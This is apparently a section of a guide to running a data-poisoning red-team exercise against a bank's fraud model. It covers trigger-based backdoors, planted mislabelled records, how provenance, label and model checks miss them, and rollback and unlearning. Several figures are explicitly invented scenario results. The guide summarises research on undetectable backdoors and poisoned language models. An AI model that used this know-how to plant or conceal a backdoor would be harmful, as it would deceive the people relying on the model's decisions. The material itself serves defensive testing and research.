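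### Six measurements

| Measurement | Definition | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of frauds with the trigger that the model approves | 70% for poisoned models, 12% for comparison models |
| Change in catch rate | Catch rate of the poisoned models minus that of the comparison models, on unaltered payments | −0.1 percentage points |
| Spill-over | The same difference within one group of real payments | −8 points at small merchants |
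| Share of planted records flagged | Planted records that a check flags, divided by all planted records | 30 of 200, or 15% |
| False alarms | Clean records that the check flags, divided by all clean records | 0.4%, or 320 a day |
| Time to detection | Time from a planted record's arrival until a person suspects tampering | 9 days |

The attack success rate is misleading unless it is set against the results of the comparison models, which also miss some frauds. In the bank's invented result, the poison accounts for 58 of the 70 percentage points. Esfandiari and colleagues measured a success rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, without poisoning the training data, because the usual calculation includes images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class.

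A model can always catch more fraud by flagging more payments, so before comparing catch rates, the bank should adjust the models' thresholds so that they all flag the same share of genuine payments.

If the bank tests 20 groups of merchants for spill-over and accepts a one-in-20 risk of a false positive for each, it should expect one false positive on average, even if the poison did nothing. It can retest any suspicious group with new seeds and another week of payments.

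The false-alarm rate determines whether an analyst could use a check. In the 200-record design, eight planted payments arrive each day among 80,000 real ones. Even if a check flagged all eight, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would add 320 false alarms, and the analyst would have to open 41 alerts for each planted payment.

To measure time to detection, the bank should separately record when the first alert appeared, when somebody opened it, and when somebody suspected tampering. An analyst who treats the test purchases as ordinary card fraud hasn't detected poisoning. If nobody notices by the end of the exercise, the bank should record the result as "not detected by day 35", because leaving such cases out would make the average detection time look shorter than it was. The bank should also compare the detection time with its training schedule. If a real attack took nine days to notice, at least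 one weekly model would already have learned from the poisoned data.

### How detection methods work and fail

*Provenance checks* show where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The bank could compare every transaction in the training table with the payment system's original. This would expose edits made from the lent engineer's account, unless that account could also change the original. It would miss the test purchases, because their records accurately describe real payments. Esfandiari and colleagues warn that standard security practice does little against insiders or people who use a trusted name.

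*Outlier checks* look for records that differ from the rest, such as payments with a merchant code that doesn't belong to any merchant. *Label checks* look for records whose labels disagree with those of similar records. The 200 planted payments resemble fraud but are labelled "genuine", so a label check has a good chance of finding them. It may also flag recent frauds that are still labelled "genuine" because cardholders haven't disputed them yet, and an analyst may have to sort through many of these. A label check won't find clean-label poison, because the labels on those records are correct.

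*Tests on the trained model* often search for a small change to the input that flips many of the model's answers. The bank could try each of the 10,000 possible merchant codes on the 360 frauds that the model flags in a day, and look for a code that makes most of them pass. That requires 3.6 million scores, which is feasible. If the trigger also depended on the hour and on one of 100 ranges of amounts, the search would require 8.6 billion scores.

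Such a search can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) cites research in which adding a tennis ball or antlers to a picture made an unpoisoned classifier mislabel it. At the bank, the code of a merchant with almost no fraud might have a similar effect. The team can run the search on the comparison models too, but a defender facing a real attack may have no model known to be clean.

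Many methods from the research literature are also too disruptive for ordinary use. Of the eight defences Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reviewed, one needs 1,000 models and another makes training three to 12 times slower. The exercise should measure the checks the bank runs, and any method it might adopt later belongs in a separate test on the copy.

### What the 2025 detection proof establishes

The theorem by Esfandiari and colleagues compares a dataset known to be clean with a suspect one. For a given input, their test measures how odd each possible label would look beside the records in a dataset, and keeps the labels that aren't too odd. For a payment, the set of labels kept might contain "fraud", "genuine", both or neither. With a threshold ε of 0.05, the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the data is exchangeable, meaning that every order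 of the records is equally likely.

Two independent clean datasets produce two such sets, and both contain the true label at least (1 − ε)² of the time, or 90.25%. The sets should therefore fail to share a label at most 9.75% of the time. An effective attack, as the paper defines it, leaves only the attacker's label in the set from the poisoned data and excludes that label from the set from the clean data. The two sets then have no label in common, which is how the test detects the poison.

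The guarantee depends heavily on the definition. If the poison shifts the model only slightly towards the attacker's answer, the two sets separate only at a high threshold, where separation would be unsurprising. The attack might still succeed, but the guarantee would be of little use.

The bank also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Shopping habits change from month to month, so its payments aren't exchangeable, and the two sets could separate because of Christmas shopping. The bank would need a set of past payments it knew to be clean, and Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how large that set must be. Their definition of an attack covers changes to existing records but leaves out attacks that add records to create a false pattern, as the 200-record design does.

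In their experiments, when they poisoned 0.002% of CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 69% of images with the trigger, and the test missed 48% of such images. At 0.01%, the attack worked 98% of the time and the test missed only about 6%. The test was therefore weakest against an attack that used very little poison but often succeeded. Against a clean-label attack, it missed 9% of images with the trigger and flagged 3% of clean images. At the bank, that 3% rate would produce 2,400 false alarms a day.

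*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data can't use a secret key to protect the rule that triggers the backdoor. The attacker's training procedure has to learn the rule from labelled examples, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule.

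In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy and did no better than chance when it was hard. But the defender must already have examples with and without the trigger, so the result doesn't help an analyst who has no reason to suspect a backdoor. The bank's blue team will get such examples from the manifest after the exercise and can use them to check whether a new blocking rule covers the whole trigger.

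An attacker who controls the training process can hide a backdoor much better than one who controls only the data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that such an attacker can plant backdoors in a large class of networks, and that even a defender who can read every weight has almost no chance of detecting them. Testing finished models therefore can't replace controls on who may change the training code.

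### Mithridates: an audit of the training settings

The red team's results show how the pipeline responds to only one attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed Mithridates for engineers who don't know which backdoor to expect.

The audit uses a deliberately easy test task. The auditor covers 5% of an input with an artificial pattern, attaches a chosen label, and trains models on data with increasing numbers of these inputs. Because the pattern is so large, a model should learn it from fewer examples than a realistic backdoor would need. An attacker would gain little from such a large trigger, since a patch of that size can fool an unpoisoned model.

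The *resistance point* is roughly the share of training data that must be poisoned for the attack's success rate to reach the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it was 0.006%, or three images out of 50,000.

Mithridates then looks for safer training settings. Engineers already try many settings, such as different learning rates and batch sizes, to make a model more accurate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added the test task to the data at twice the resistance point and searched for settings that kept the model accurate but stopped it from learning the task. Across five image and text datasets, the new settings raised the resistance point by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. Against four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10, the factor was 2.7 to 3.7.

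Larger gains in resistance reduced accuracy much more. Raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and a hundredfold increase lowered it by 42. The safer settings also harmed rare classes more. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from the training data, those settings made the model worse at recognising cats.

This matters for the bank because fraud makes up only 0.5% of its payments, and a new kind of fraud begins as a handful of records, much like a backdoor. Settings that stop the model from learning small patterns might stop it from learning the new fraud as well as the backdoor. The bank should check the catch rate for rare frauds before it adopts any of these settings.

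The bank would also have to adapt the test task, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov didn't try it on tables of transactions. If a payment had 40 fields, a pattern covering 5% of them would include only two, and the bank would have to show by experiment that its model learned this pattern more easily than other triggers. The audit took 27 training runs, which is a manageable number. The two searches took 99 and 360 runs, and a bank that trains weekly would need almost nine years to do that many.

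The later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that a resistance point measured on one dataset may not hold for another. In the bank's training data, a share of 0.006% would be 120 records instead of three. The bank should therefore run the audit on its full dataset and report the count as well as the share.

### How assumptions about the attacker can exaggerate a threat

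An exercise can overstate the danger if the red team gives itself more power than a real attacker would have. Researchers have argued over this problem in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Each device trains the current model on its own data and sends the change to a central server, which averages the changes.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) observed that earlier studies of attacks on overall accuracy typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25%. The research team, which included two people from Google, considered 0.1% of devices a realistic maximum for attackers who alter the data on a device, and 0.01% for those who break into the device and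 alter the model updates directly.

Within these limits, poisoned data lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 86.6% to 85.1%, even though the server used plain averaging and no defence. The server picks a small fraction of the devices for each training round, so many rounds include no attacker. Direct manipulation did more damage, lowering accuracy on a shopping dataset from 85.4% to 76.4%. But simple defences, such as a limit on the size of each device's change, kept the drop in accuracy to about one percentage point or less.

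Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, object that an attacker doesn't need to break into real phones, because one computer can imitate many of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that companies already keep out fake accounts. When fake devices made up 10% of the participants, Cao and Gong's attack reduced accuracy on a shopping dataset by 32% despite a standard defence. They also argue that security depends on the worst case. A single compromised device could do serious damage if the server happened to pick it near the end of training.

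Later studies support both sides. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) defeated eight defences by pushing the model in a consistent direction across training rounds, and concluded that federated learning systems are "considerably less robust than previously thought". But *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reports a negligible loss of accuracy when up to 5% of participants had poisoned data.

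Chen, Zhao and colleagues (*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, 2026) also conclude that idealised tests often overstate the risk. Under more practical conditions, several attacks stopped working well or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. Attack success also fluctuated, so they recommend reporting its average and variation over the last tenth of training instead of a single final score.

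Much of this dispute is about how many devices an attacker can control. Shejwalkar and colleagues also studied only attacks on overall accuracy, so their results are weak evidence about backdoors. The bank can still avoid the error they identified by reporting each attack success rate with the access the attack requires, such as the ability to change labels. It should report results for every seed and every weekly model, since the highest success rate alone would exaggerate the threat.

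### When a screen catches nothing

The red team can test the intake checks without training a model. If it divides its 200 records into 20 independently built batches of 10 and a copy of the checks flags none of the batches, the observed catch rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

If the screen catches a share c of such batches, the chance that it misses all 20 is (1 − c)²⁰. A screen that catches 10% of batches would still miss all 20 about 12% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the value of c at which that chance falls to 5%:

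c = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

The bank can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the screen catches no more than 13.9% of batches like these. This upper bound would be 45% after five misses in a row and would fall below 5% only after 59.

The calculation fails if the batches aren't independent. Twenty versions of the same idea with slightly different amounts are little better than one batch, for which the upper bound is 95%. Different people should build the batches from different frauds without sharing their designs. The 20 live purchases don't count as 20 batches because they all come from the same shop and plan. Even with independent batches, the bound doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a method the red team never tried.

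The same formula works for false alarms. In one CIFAR-10 experiment by Esfandiari and colleagues, the test flagged none of 500 clean images, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 0.6%. At the bank, a rate of 0.6% would mean almost 480 false alarms a day.

### The closing replay

After the live test, the red and blue teams go through the events together to find out why a check failed. The red team brings the manifest and its activity log, and the blue team brings its alerts, system logs and notes. The control team adds the times when it gave the red team help, such as the engineer's account. The three teams combine these records into a single timeline.

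The blue team should write its own account before it sees the manifest, because a strange log entry looks more obvious once everyone knows what it meant. The ECB notes that defenders may find it hard to switch to cooperation straight after a test, and expects the red team to acknowledge what the defenders did well.

The ECB's guidance on the joint exercise after the replay lists five kinds of activity to examine. The same five kinds are useful for sorting the events on the timeline, because each calls for a different repair.

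| What happened | Possible case at the bank | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The logs show nothing | Someone edits a stored payment and the database keeps no record of it | Logging |
| The logs show the activity, but nobody detected it | The database records the edit, but no alert uses that log | Detection rules |
| An alert appeared, but staff handled it wrongly | An analyst closes it as a typing error | Training and instructions |
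| The response didn't work | Engineers change the account's password, but an open session stays active | Response procedure |
| The response closed the route, but the attacker still succeeded | Engineers block the account after the training job has copied the edited record | Speed of response |

The teams can then repeat selected steps, with the red team making the same edits while the blue team watches the logs and reports what appears. They don't need to retrain a model, because the copy already contains the results. If the blue team recorded suspicious activity that matches nothing in the manifest, the control team has to investigate it separately, since it could be a false alarm or a real intruder.

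After the replay, the blue team knows what the planted records looked like and might catch them again just from memory, so the red team has to build new records to test the repairs.

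## When to stop, and how to restore the system

A stop condition is an event, or a measurement passing a set limit, that ends or pauses the exercise. The control team should set these conditions before the red team starts, because it's harder to call off work that is going well. The control team also needs some measurements while the exercise is running so that it can decide whether to stop.

The bank needs stopping conditions for two kinds of degraded detection. The fraud model might catch less fraud, which should be impossible while the barriers hold. The defenders might also get worse at noticing tampering, or slower at handling real fraud, even if every barrier holds.

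| Condition | What it protects | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| The filter removes more or fewer records than expected | Fraud model | The training job refuses to start |
| A live payment has merchant code 4471 | Fraud model | Training and promotion stop automatically |
| A test connection from the copy reaches another network | Fraud model | The copy shuts down automatically |
| A new model catches at least 1 percentage point less of a fixed set of old frauds than last week's model | Fraud model | The promotion owner keeps last week's model |
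| Real fraud alerts wait twice as long as usual | Defenders | A control team member pauses the live test |
| Planted purchases make an intake check miss oddities it used to flag | Defenders | A control team member pauses the live test |
| The blue team prepares to delete data or halt model updates | Both | The control team lead steps in |

The automatic stop conditions rely on exact measurements, and a false alarm does little harm. The other conditions need a person's judgment because the cause may be harmless. For example, a queue of fraud alerts might grow because two analysts are ill.

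To test the intake check, the control team can set aside 200 strange records before the exercise. Each week, the team runs them through two copies of the check, one whose baseline for normal shopping includes the planted purchases and one whose baseline doesn't. Any difference between the results comes from the planted purchases.

The European Commission's regulation gives the control team lead the power to suspend a test. The lead may be asleep when a training job starts, so the bank could let anyone on the control team or red team call a pause, but only the lead should be able to end the pause. Detection alone isn't a reason to stop. Under the regulation, the testers watch the blue team and report possible detections, and the control team contains any escalation and proposes a way to continue in secret.

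Pausing the exercise doesn't take a poisoned model out of service, so the plan must also name who can remove it. In the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and lawyers advise. At the bank, the promotion owner could switch the model and the control team lead could be accountable for the decision.

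### Why one day of live data is not enough

Even if the model stays the same, its catch rate varies from day to day. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a catch rate p measured on n frauds, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a catch rate of 90% and 400 frauds a day, this gives √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. A one-point fall is smaller than that, so if the bank stopped the exercise whenever the daily rate fell to 89%, it would stop on roughly one day in four even when nothing was wrong.

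A limit of 87%, two standard errors below normal, would cause a false alarm on about one day in 40. Over 35 days, the bank would be more likely than not to have at least one false alarm. If the true rate fell to 89%, the bank would notice on only about one day in ten.

A frozen test set of 10,000 frauds lowers the standard error to 0.3 points. With a limit of 89.4%, again two standard errors below normal, the bank would detect a fall to 89% about 90% of the time. The frauds should come from a 25-day period older than the training data of any model the bank wants to compare, so that no model was trained on them. A frozen set can't measure how well a model handles new kinds of fraud, and it misses a backdoor unless the team adds the trigger to copies of some of the frauds.

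### Late labels make a bad model look good

The live catch rate has another problem. An analyst confirms the frauds that the model flags within a day or so of the flag, but the bank often learns about the missed ones only when cardholders dispute them weeks later.

Suppose after two weeks the bank knows about every fraud it flagged and half of those it missed. A healthy model flags 360 of a day's 400 frauds and misses 40, of which the bank knows about 20, so its catch rate appears to be 360 out of 380, or 94.7%. A damaged model that catches only 85% flags 340 and misses 60, of which the bank knows about 30, so its rate appears to be 91.9%. Anyone who compared 91.9% with the usual 90% would conclude that the model had improved.

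The bank should therefore compare fraud figures of the same age, such as this month's after two weeks with last month's after two weeks. By then, the bank will have replaced the model on its weekly schedule. For a faster warning, it can watch the number of payments flagged each day, which needs no labels but reveals only large failures.

### Comparing models on the same frauds

If the bank tests two models on separate sets of 10,000 frauds, each result has its own chance error, and the difference between the results has a standard error of about 0.42 percentage points. The standard error is smaller if both models score the same 10,000 frauds, because the many frauds on which they agree don't add to the difference.

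Suppose that, out of 10,000 frauds, last week's model catches 150 that the new one misses, and the new one catches 50 that last week's misses. The new model then catches 100 fewer frauds, a fall of one percentage point. The standard error depends mainly on the 200 disagreements and is about √200 / 10,000, or 0.14 percentage points, so the fall is about seven times the standard error.

The bank can make the same comparison on live payments by having last week's model score them too, without acting on its scores. If the two models disagree in the same proportions as before, a one-point fall would be almost four standard errors over a week's 2,800 frauds, once the labels had arrived. It would be less than two standard errors if the bank tracked only the live model's weekly rate.

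A reliable difference between models doesn't prove that poison caused it, so the control team should know how much successive models usually differ before setting the limit.

### Rolling back after an accident

Suppose an engineer mistakenly loads the 200 poisoned payments from the copy into the live transaction table on a Thursday. The loading program gives them that day's date and new transaction numbers. Their tags no longer match, so the filter misses them and removes only the expected 20 test purchases. The automatic search for merchant code 4471 should have stopped the training job, but somebody scheduled the search for Mondays only. On Friday the job trains a new model on data that includes the 200 payments, the model goes into service on Saturday, and the control team finds out on Monday evening.

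The Coalition for Secure AI's plan for real incidents starts by returning to an earlier model, then moves on to cleaning the data, retraining and testing. Adapted to the bank, the order could be:

1. *Halt promotion and retraining.* The team also suspends any job that deletes old models, logs or backups.
2. *Save evidence.* The team copies the live model, its settings and the access logs to storage that nobody can change. The large training tables can wait until after the next step, because nothing will overwrite them while training is off.
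3. *Return to the last model known to be unaffected.* This is last week's model, because its training data predates Thursday.
4. *Restore data and features.* The team removes the 200 payments, recalculates the shop averages, clears the caches, and adds the new transaction numbers to the manifest.
5. *Retrain if needed.* The next scheduled run will produce a clean model on Friday anyway. An earlier run is worthwhile only if last week's model performs clearly worse on recent fraud.
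6. *Test the new model.* The team compares it with last week's model on the frozen frauds, then repeats the backdoor test on copies of those frauds, where the attack success rate should be close to the comparison models' 12%. The team also checks for spill-over at small merchants.
7. *Return to service in stages.* The new model first scores payments silently, then decides 5% of them, then all of them.

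The 5% stage covers about 20 frauds a day, so the daily catch rate has a standard error of 6.7 points. This stage can reveal a crash or a surge in declined payments, but the bank has to rely on the earlier tests to rule out a small drop in the catch rate.

#### Why restoring the model isn't enough

If the bank stopped after the third step and switched training back on, the rollback would last only until Saturday, because Friday's training job would read the same 200 payments and produce another poisoned model. The payments would stay in the 25-day window for four training runs, including the first, so the bank could be using poisoned models for about a month. Removing the payments without changing the model would also fail, because Saturday's poisoned model would stay in service for the rest of the week.

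The previous model may also be poisoned. If planted records arrived unnoticed for 35 days, five weekly models could have been trained on them, and the bank would need the sixth most recent. It should keep at least six, along with the programs that compute their inputs. If engineers have since changed how they calculate a shop's average sale, the new figures won't match the kind an old model was trained on. A model more than a month old may also miss recent kinds of fraud, so the bank should compare it with the poisoned one before switching.

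### Decisions already made about customers

Rolling back the model changes only future decisions. Between Saturday and Monday, the poisoned model scored about 240,000 payments, including about 1,200 fraudulent ones. The bank can run these payments through last week's model and review any on which the two models disagree.

The poisoned model approved some payments that last week's model would have flagged. An analyst can check these payments and contact the cardholders without waiting for a dispute. Checking them also corrects their labels before the next training run.

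The others are payments that the poisoned model flagged but last week's model would have approved. If the bank blocked a genuine customer's card, it should unblock the card, tell the customer, and remove the suspicion from every record it reached, such as a credit assessment or a fraud database that other banks use.

Two clean models from different weeks would also disagree on some payments, so the bank can't tell which mistakes the poison caused. It should correct them all, because customers shouldn't have to prove that an exercise they knew nothing about caused their problem.

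### Full retraining or machine unlearning

Retraining takes the bank little extra work because it already retrains every week. Machine unlearning is more tempting for a company whose model takes months to train.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) reports the tests that *Position* cites. The researchers tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions, with a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. They used two models, one that classified the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Poison made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data, and results were typically averaged over eight runs for images and five for text.

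In one experiment, 1,250 poisoned images cut an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Full retraining without them restored it to 89.2%. The best unlearning method, which continued training on the remaining clean images, reached 86.7%. Another method retrained only the last layers and left accuracy at 43.3%, while two others left the model no better than guessing.

Continued training usually failed to remove targeted poison, but the model still performed well on other images, so accuracy alone would have made the repair look successful. None of the eight methods matched retraining across all the attacks, and methods that worked on images often didn't work on text.

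Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a method with little computing power can't move them back. The poison also pushes the weights in a direction that training on clean data barely affects. Their experiments on simple models supported both explanations.

*MUBox* reports better results against a simple backdoor. Its models learned from 5,000 images, each with a small patch in the corner and a false label. Given the full list of these images, all but five of the unlearning methods tested removed the backdoor and kept the model accurate. Three of those five had lowered the success of a different attack that used swapped labels.

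In *The Unseen Threat* (2026), models that had supposedly forgotten clean examples recognised slightly altered versions of them more often than retrained models did. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses a checkpoint from earlier in training to estimate how the unwanted data changed the weights, then subtracts that change. This is a reason to keep checkpoints, but the paper tested the method by removing information from language models, not by removing poison.

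#### When the list is incomplete

*Potion* warns that even full retraining can fail if the list of manipulated examples is incomplete. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data and retrained without the examples they had identified. The harm remained even when they had identified 80% of the manipulated examples.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for removing the effect of 1,000 corrupted images from a model, using lists that covered between 10% and 100% of those images. On average, models retrained without the listed images gave the correct label to 54% of the corrupted ones. The paper's own method, REM, reached 81%, with equally good accuracy on clean images. REM adds spare neurons to the model, steers the effect of the corrupted images into them, and then removes those neurons. Retraining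 did worst when the corrupted images shared a trigger, because a few unlisted images were enough to teach the model the trigger again.

The bank's manifest should list every planted record, but records outside it can teach the model the same behaviour. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour. The two are the same only if the list of examples to remove includes every example of that behaviour in the training data. The manifest leaves out, for example, any real frauds that the poisoned model approved and the bank recorded as genuine.

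The bank's best choice is to correct those labels and retrain from scratch without the planted records. A company that can't afford full retraining and uses unlearning to remove the poison's influence should test the resulting model with the trigger before deploying it, and compare its results with those of a model that was never trained on the poison.

### Restoration duties under EU rules

Article 7 of the European Commission's regulation lists what testers must do to restore systems after a simulated attack. The rules cover attacks on computer systems but don't mention trained models, so some of the bank's tasks below go beyond what the rules require.

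| Duty in Article 7 | Possible task at the bank |
|---|---|
| Report compromised accounts and securely delete stolen passwords and keys | The red team hands over a list of the logins it found, and the bank changes the passwords |
| Securely dispose of other data collected during the test | The control team checks that no tester has kept customers' payments |
| Deactivate remote-control channels | The red team removes every program that let it control the bank's computers from outside |
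| Remove backdoors and other malware | The red team closes any hidden way into a system, and the bank also deletes the poisoned models |
| Notify breaches where necessary | Lawyers decide whether a tester's access to customers' records requires a report |
| Set procedures for restoring backups later | The bank adds a cleaning step to its instructions for restoring transaction tables |

If the bank has to keep one poisoned model as evidence, it should store the model offline, with a named owner and a deletion date.

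The 20 test purchases are real payments, so the bank can't erase them from its accounts, but it can refund them and keep them out of every table used for training. If the red team edited one of its purchases, the control team restores the original value from the manifest.

#### Restoring a backup months later

The regulation's provision on backups concerns malware and tools installed during the test, but it applies equally well to planted data. In the accident above, the backups from Thursday to Monday contain the 200 poisoned payments, and the control team may no longer exist by the time an engineer restores one of them.

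Changing the restoration procedure is safer than editing the old backups, since a mistake in editing could damage the bank's only copy of genuine payments. After restoring any transaction table from the affected dates, the engineer runs the filter before other programs can read the table, then recalculates the shop averages. The procedure should also cover backups of the model registry, which may contain the poisoned model.

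For this to work, the bank must keep the tag table and the secret key for as long as it keeps the manifest. It should also rehearse the procedure on a separate machine. If the filter doesn't find the 200 payments in Sunday's backup, somebody probably forgot to add the payments' new transaction numbers to the list.

### Restoring the defenders

During the exercise, the bank may have made exceptions to its normal security rules, such as stopping the fraud system from blocking the test cards or letting the lent engineer's account log in at unusual hours. An attacker who found one of these exceptions could use it too. The control team should list each exception at the time, with an owner and an end date, and confirm afterwards that the old rule works again. For example, it can try a payment with a cancelled test card and check that the bank declines it.

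The filter is the exception and has to stay until at least day 60. If the payment processor also excluded the purchases from its own model's data, that exclusion needs a separate end date.

Detectors that learn from recent data also need a reset. If an intake check compares new records with the previous month's, the bank can recalculate its baseline for normal shopping without the planted purchases, or wait a month for them to drop out. Waiting isn't enough for a detector that updates its old settings instead of starting afresh, so the bank should restore a version from before the exercise and retrain it on clean data.

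The blue team's reactions can also change a detector. An analyst may have marked real purchases at the test shop as fraud, or muted an alert that kept going off. The control team should show the analyst these changes and reverse the ones that only made sense during the exercise. A new rule that would catch a real attacker can stay. The team then runs the 200 strange records through the checks again. If the checks miss any records they flagged before the exercise, somebody has to find out why.

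The regulation requires the control team lead to tell the blue team about the test once the active phase ends. The bank's lead should also tell the analysts when the last planted record has been removed, so they don't dismiss the next strange group of payments as part of the exercise.

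## What to do if a real attack is found

An exercise gets people to look closely at training data they normally ignore, so it may turn up tampering that the red team didn't do. The bank then has to work out which suspicious activity came from the exercise and which might have come from a real attacker. Security teams call this *deconfliction*.

### The activity log

Google's AI red team has to keep a detailed log of everything that happens during an exercise. Fabian and Rosenblatt give three uses for the log. It provides an auditable trail, which protects the live systems, the data and the testers. It helps the blue team distinguish red team activity from real attacks. After the exercise, both teams use it to compare what the red team did with what the blue team noticed.

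The bank needs such a log as well as the manifest, because much of an attack leaves nothing in the training data. If somebody tries 50 passwords on the transaction database and none works, the manifest can't show whether that person was a tester. Each log entry should give the time, the account, the computer and the action. The log's times have to match the clocks on the bank's systems, since an error of one hour could make an intruder's login look like the red team's.

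An attacker might have stolen the password to the engineer's account that the control team lent to the red team. So before attributing a login on that account to the exercise, the control team should find a log entry for the same minute and the same computer.

### Thirty records that nobody planted

The bank tests a new check on the copy of the pipeline. The check looks for payments that resemble fraud but are labelled "genuine", and it flags 230. The control team compares these with the manifest and finds that 200 match. The copy gets its real payments from the live system, so the other 30 are probably in the live training data too. The control team should treat those 30 as a possible attack until it can explain them.

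The 30 payments may well be false alarms. Among 2,000,000 clean records, that would be a false-alarm rate of 0.0015%, which is very good for a check of this kind. But the bank can examine 30 payments one by one, and it can't assume they are too few to matter, since about 23 poisoned examples were enough in one of the language-model experiments.

The 30 payments might be copies of planted records that a program saved under new transaction numbers, so the control team compares both their contents and their tags with the manifest. A tester might also have forgotten to report some changes. The team should ask the testers to list everything they did in that period, without showing them the payments, because a tester who isn't sure might agree that they look familiar.

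If neither explanation fits, the payments could be real frauds that the cardholders haven't disputed yet. An analyst outside the blue team can call the cardholders, as the bank would for any suspicious payment. The control team also compares each record with the payment system's original and checks the database log for edits. The payments look like false alarms if all 30 were at unrelated shops, and like an attack if they were all at one shop and were relabelled from one account on one evening.

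Each record needs its own explanation. If 22 of 30 records turn out to be late disputes, the other eight are still suspicious, because a careful attacker would mix poisoned records with legitimate ones.

The 200 matches need checking too. The whole-record tags show whether anybody has changed a planted payment. A dishonest member of the control team could hide real poison by adding it to the manifest, but the internal auditors can guard against this by keeping their own dated copies of the manifest.

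Meanwhile, the promotion owner halts live training and keeps last week's model in service. If that model was trained on the 30 payments, the owner rolls back to an older one.

### Two opposite mistakes

An analyst who knows about the exercise may see the 30 payments, assume they are part of it and close the alert. Three or four weekly models could then learn from them. The ECB suggests that a secret test can sometimes continue under a cover story, such as a local penetration test, that explains some of what the blue team has found. The bank's control team could cause the same mistake if its cover story were a general message to ignore odd payments this month, so the story should apply only to specific purchases the team has matched to the manifest.

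The US Democratic National Committee (DNC) made the opposite mistake in August 2018, when it took a security test for an attack. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) reports that Bob Lord, the DNC's chief security officer, received alerts about a suspicious website from Lookout, a security firm that searches the internet for threats, and DigitalOcean, which hosted the site. The site imitated the login page of VoteBuilder, the party's national voter database, and looked like a nearly finished attempt to trick party officials into giving up their passwords. DigitalOcean suspended the account, and the DNC contacted federal law enforcement.

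By Thursday, the DNC knew that the site belonged to a contractor hired by the Michigan Democrats. The state party's chairman, Brandon Dillon, said his party had authorised the test but acknowledged a "misstep", according to Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says ‘Hacking Attempt’ Was Just a Phishing Test*. Lord called the test unauthorised. Both descriptions can be true, because a state party can decide to test its own staff, but VoteBuilder had thousands of users around the country and nobody had told the DNC.

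The alarm worked well, since outsiders spotted the site before anyone had used it to collect passwords. Lord told Barrow that he wanted to encourage such tests but testers must notify the other parties concerned. Calling Lord beforehand could probably have kept law enforcement out of it. The bank's payment processor could also notice the test purchases before the bank's staff do, so the processor's contact person needs the control team's phone number.

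The control team should attribute activity to the exercise only when it can match that activity to the manifest or the log. At the bank, mistaking a real attack for the exercise can leave poisoned models in service for weeks, whereas the opposite mistake usually wastes a few days of work.

### Letting an escalation run, or stopping it

If the blue team finds planted purchases and responds as though they were real, the ECB advises the control team to let the escalation run, because the test partly measures that response. The control team should step in only if the escalation would have an unwanted effect on the business or involve outside parties inappropriately. The ECB's examples are defenders shutting down critical servers, reporting the incident to a supervisor or filing a police report. The control team lead then pauses the test and reveals as little as possible, so that the test can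 continue later.

If the blue team has already involved the police or another authority and the control team can't stop the escalation, the ECB wants the test halted immediately and at least partly revealed. If a real attack happens during a test, the ECB accepts that the control team may have to reveal the test so that the blue team can tell it apart from the attack, and the rest of the test can be postponed.

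This advice applies only when the control team knows what the blue team has found. Here it doesn't know, because 30 payments are still unexplained. The control team can tell the blue team not to worry about the activity it has matched to the exercise, but it shouldn't delay a police report about the rest.

The ECB describes "catch-and-release" for tests in which the blue team keeps catching the testers. The blue team reports each suspicious sign over a dedicated channel, and the red team confirms or denies that it belongs to the test. The bank could use the same channel for deconfliction. The blue team would have to leave out confidential details unrelated to the test, especially if the testers are outside contractors.

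The Coalition for Secure AI's framework, by contrast, is for real incidents. It makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident, while an AI engineer runs the technical investigation. Communications staff handle external messages, and the legal team is accountable for them. The framework has no equivalent of a control team, so the bank has to decide when command passes from the control team lead to the incident commander.

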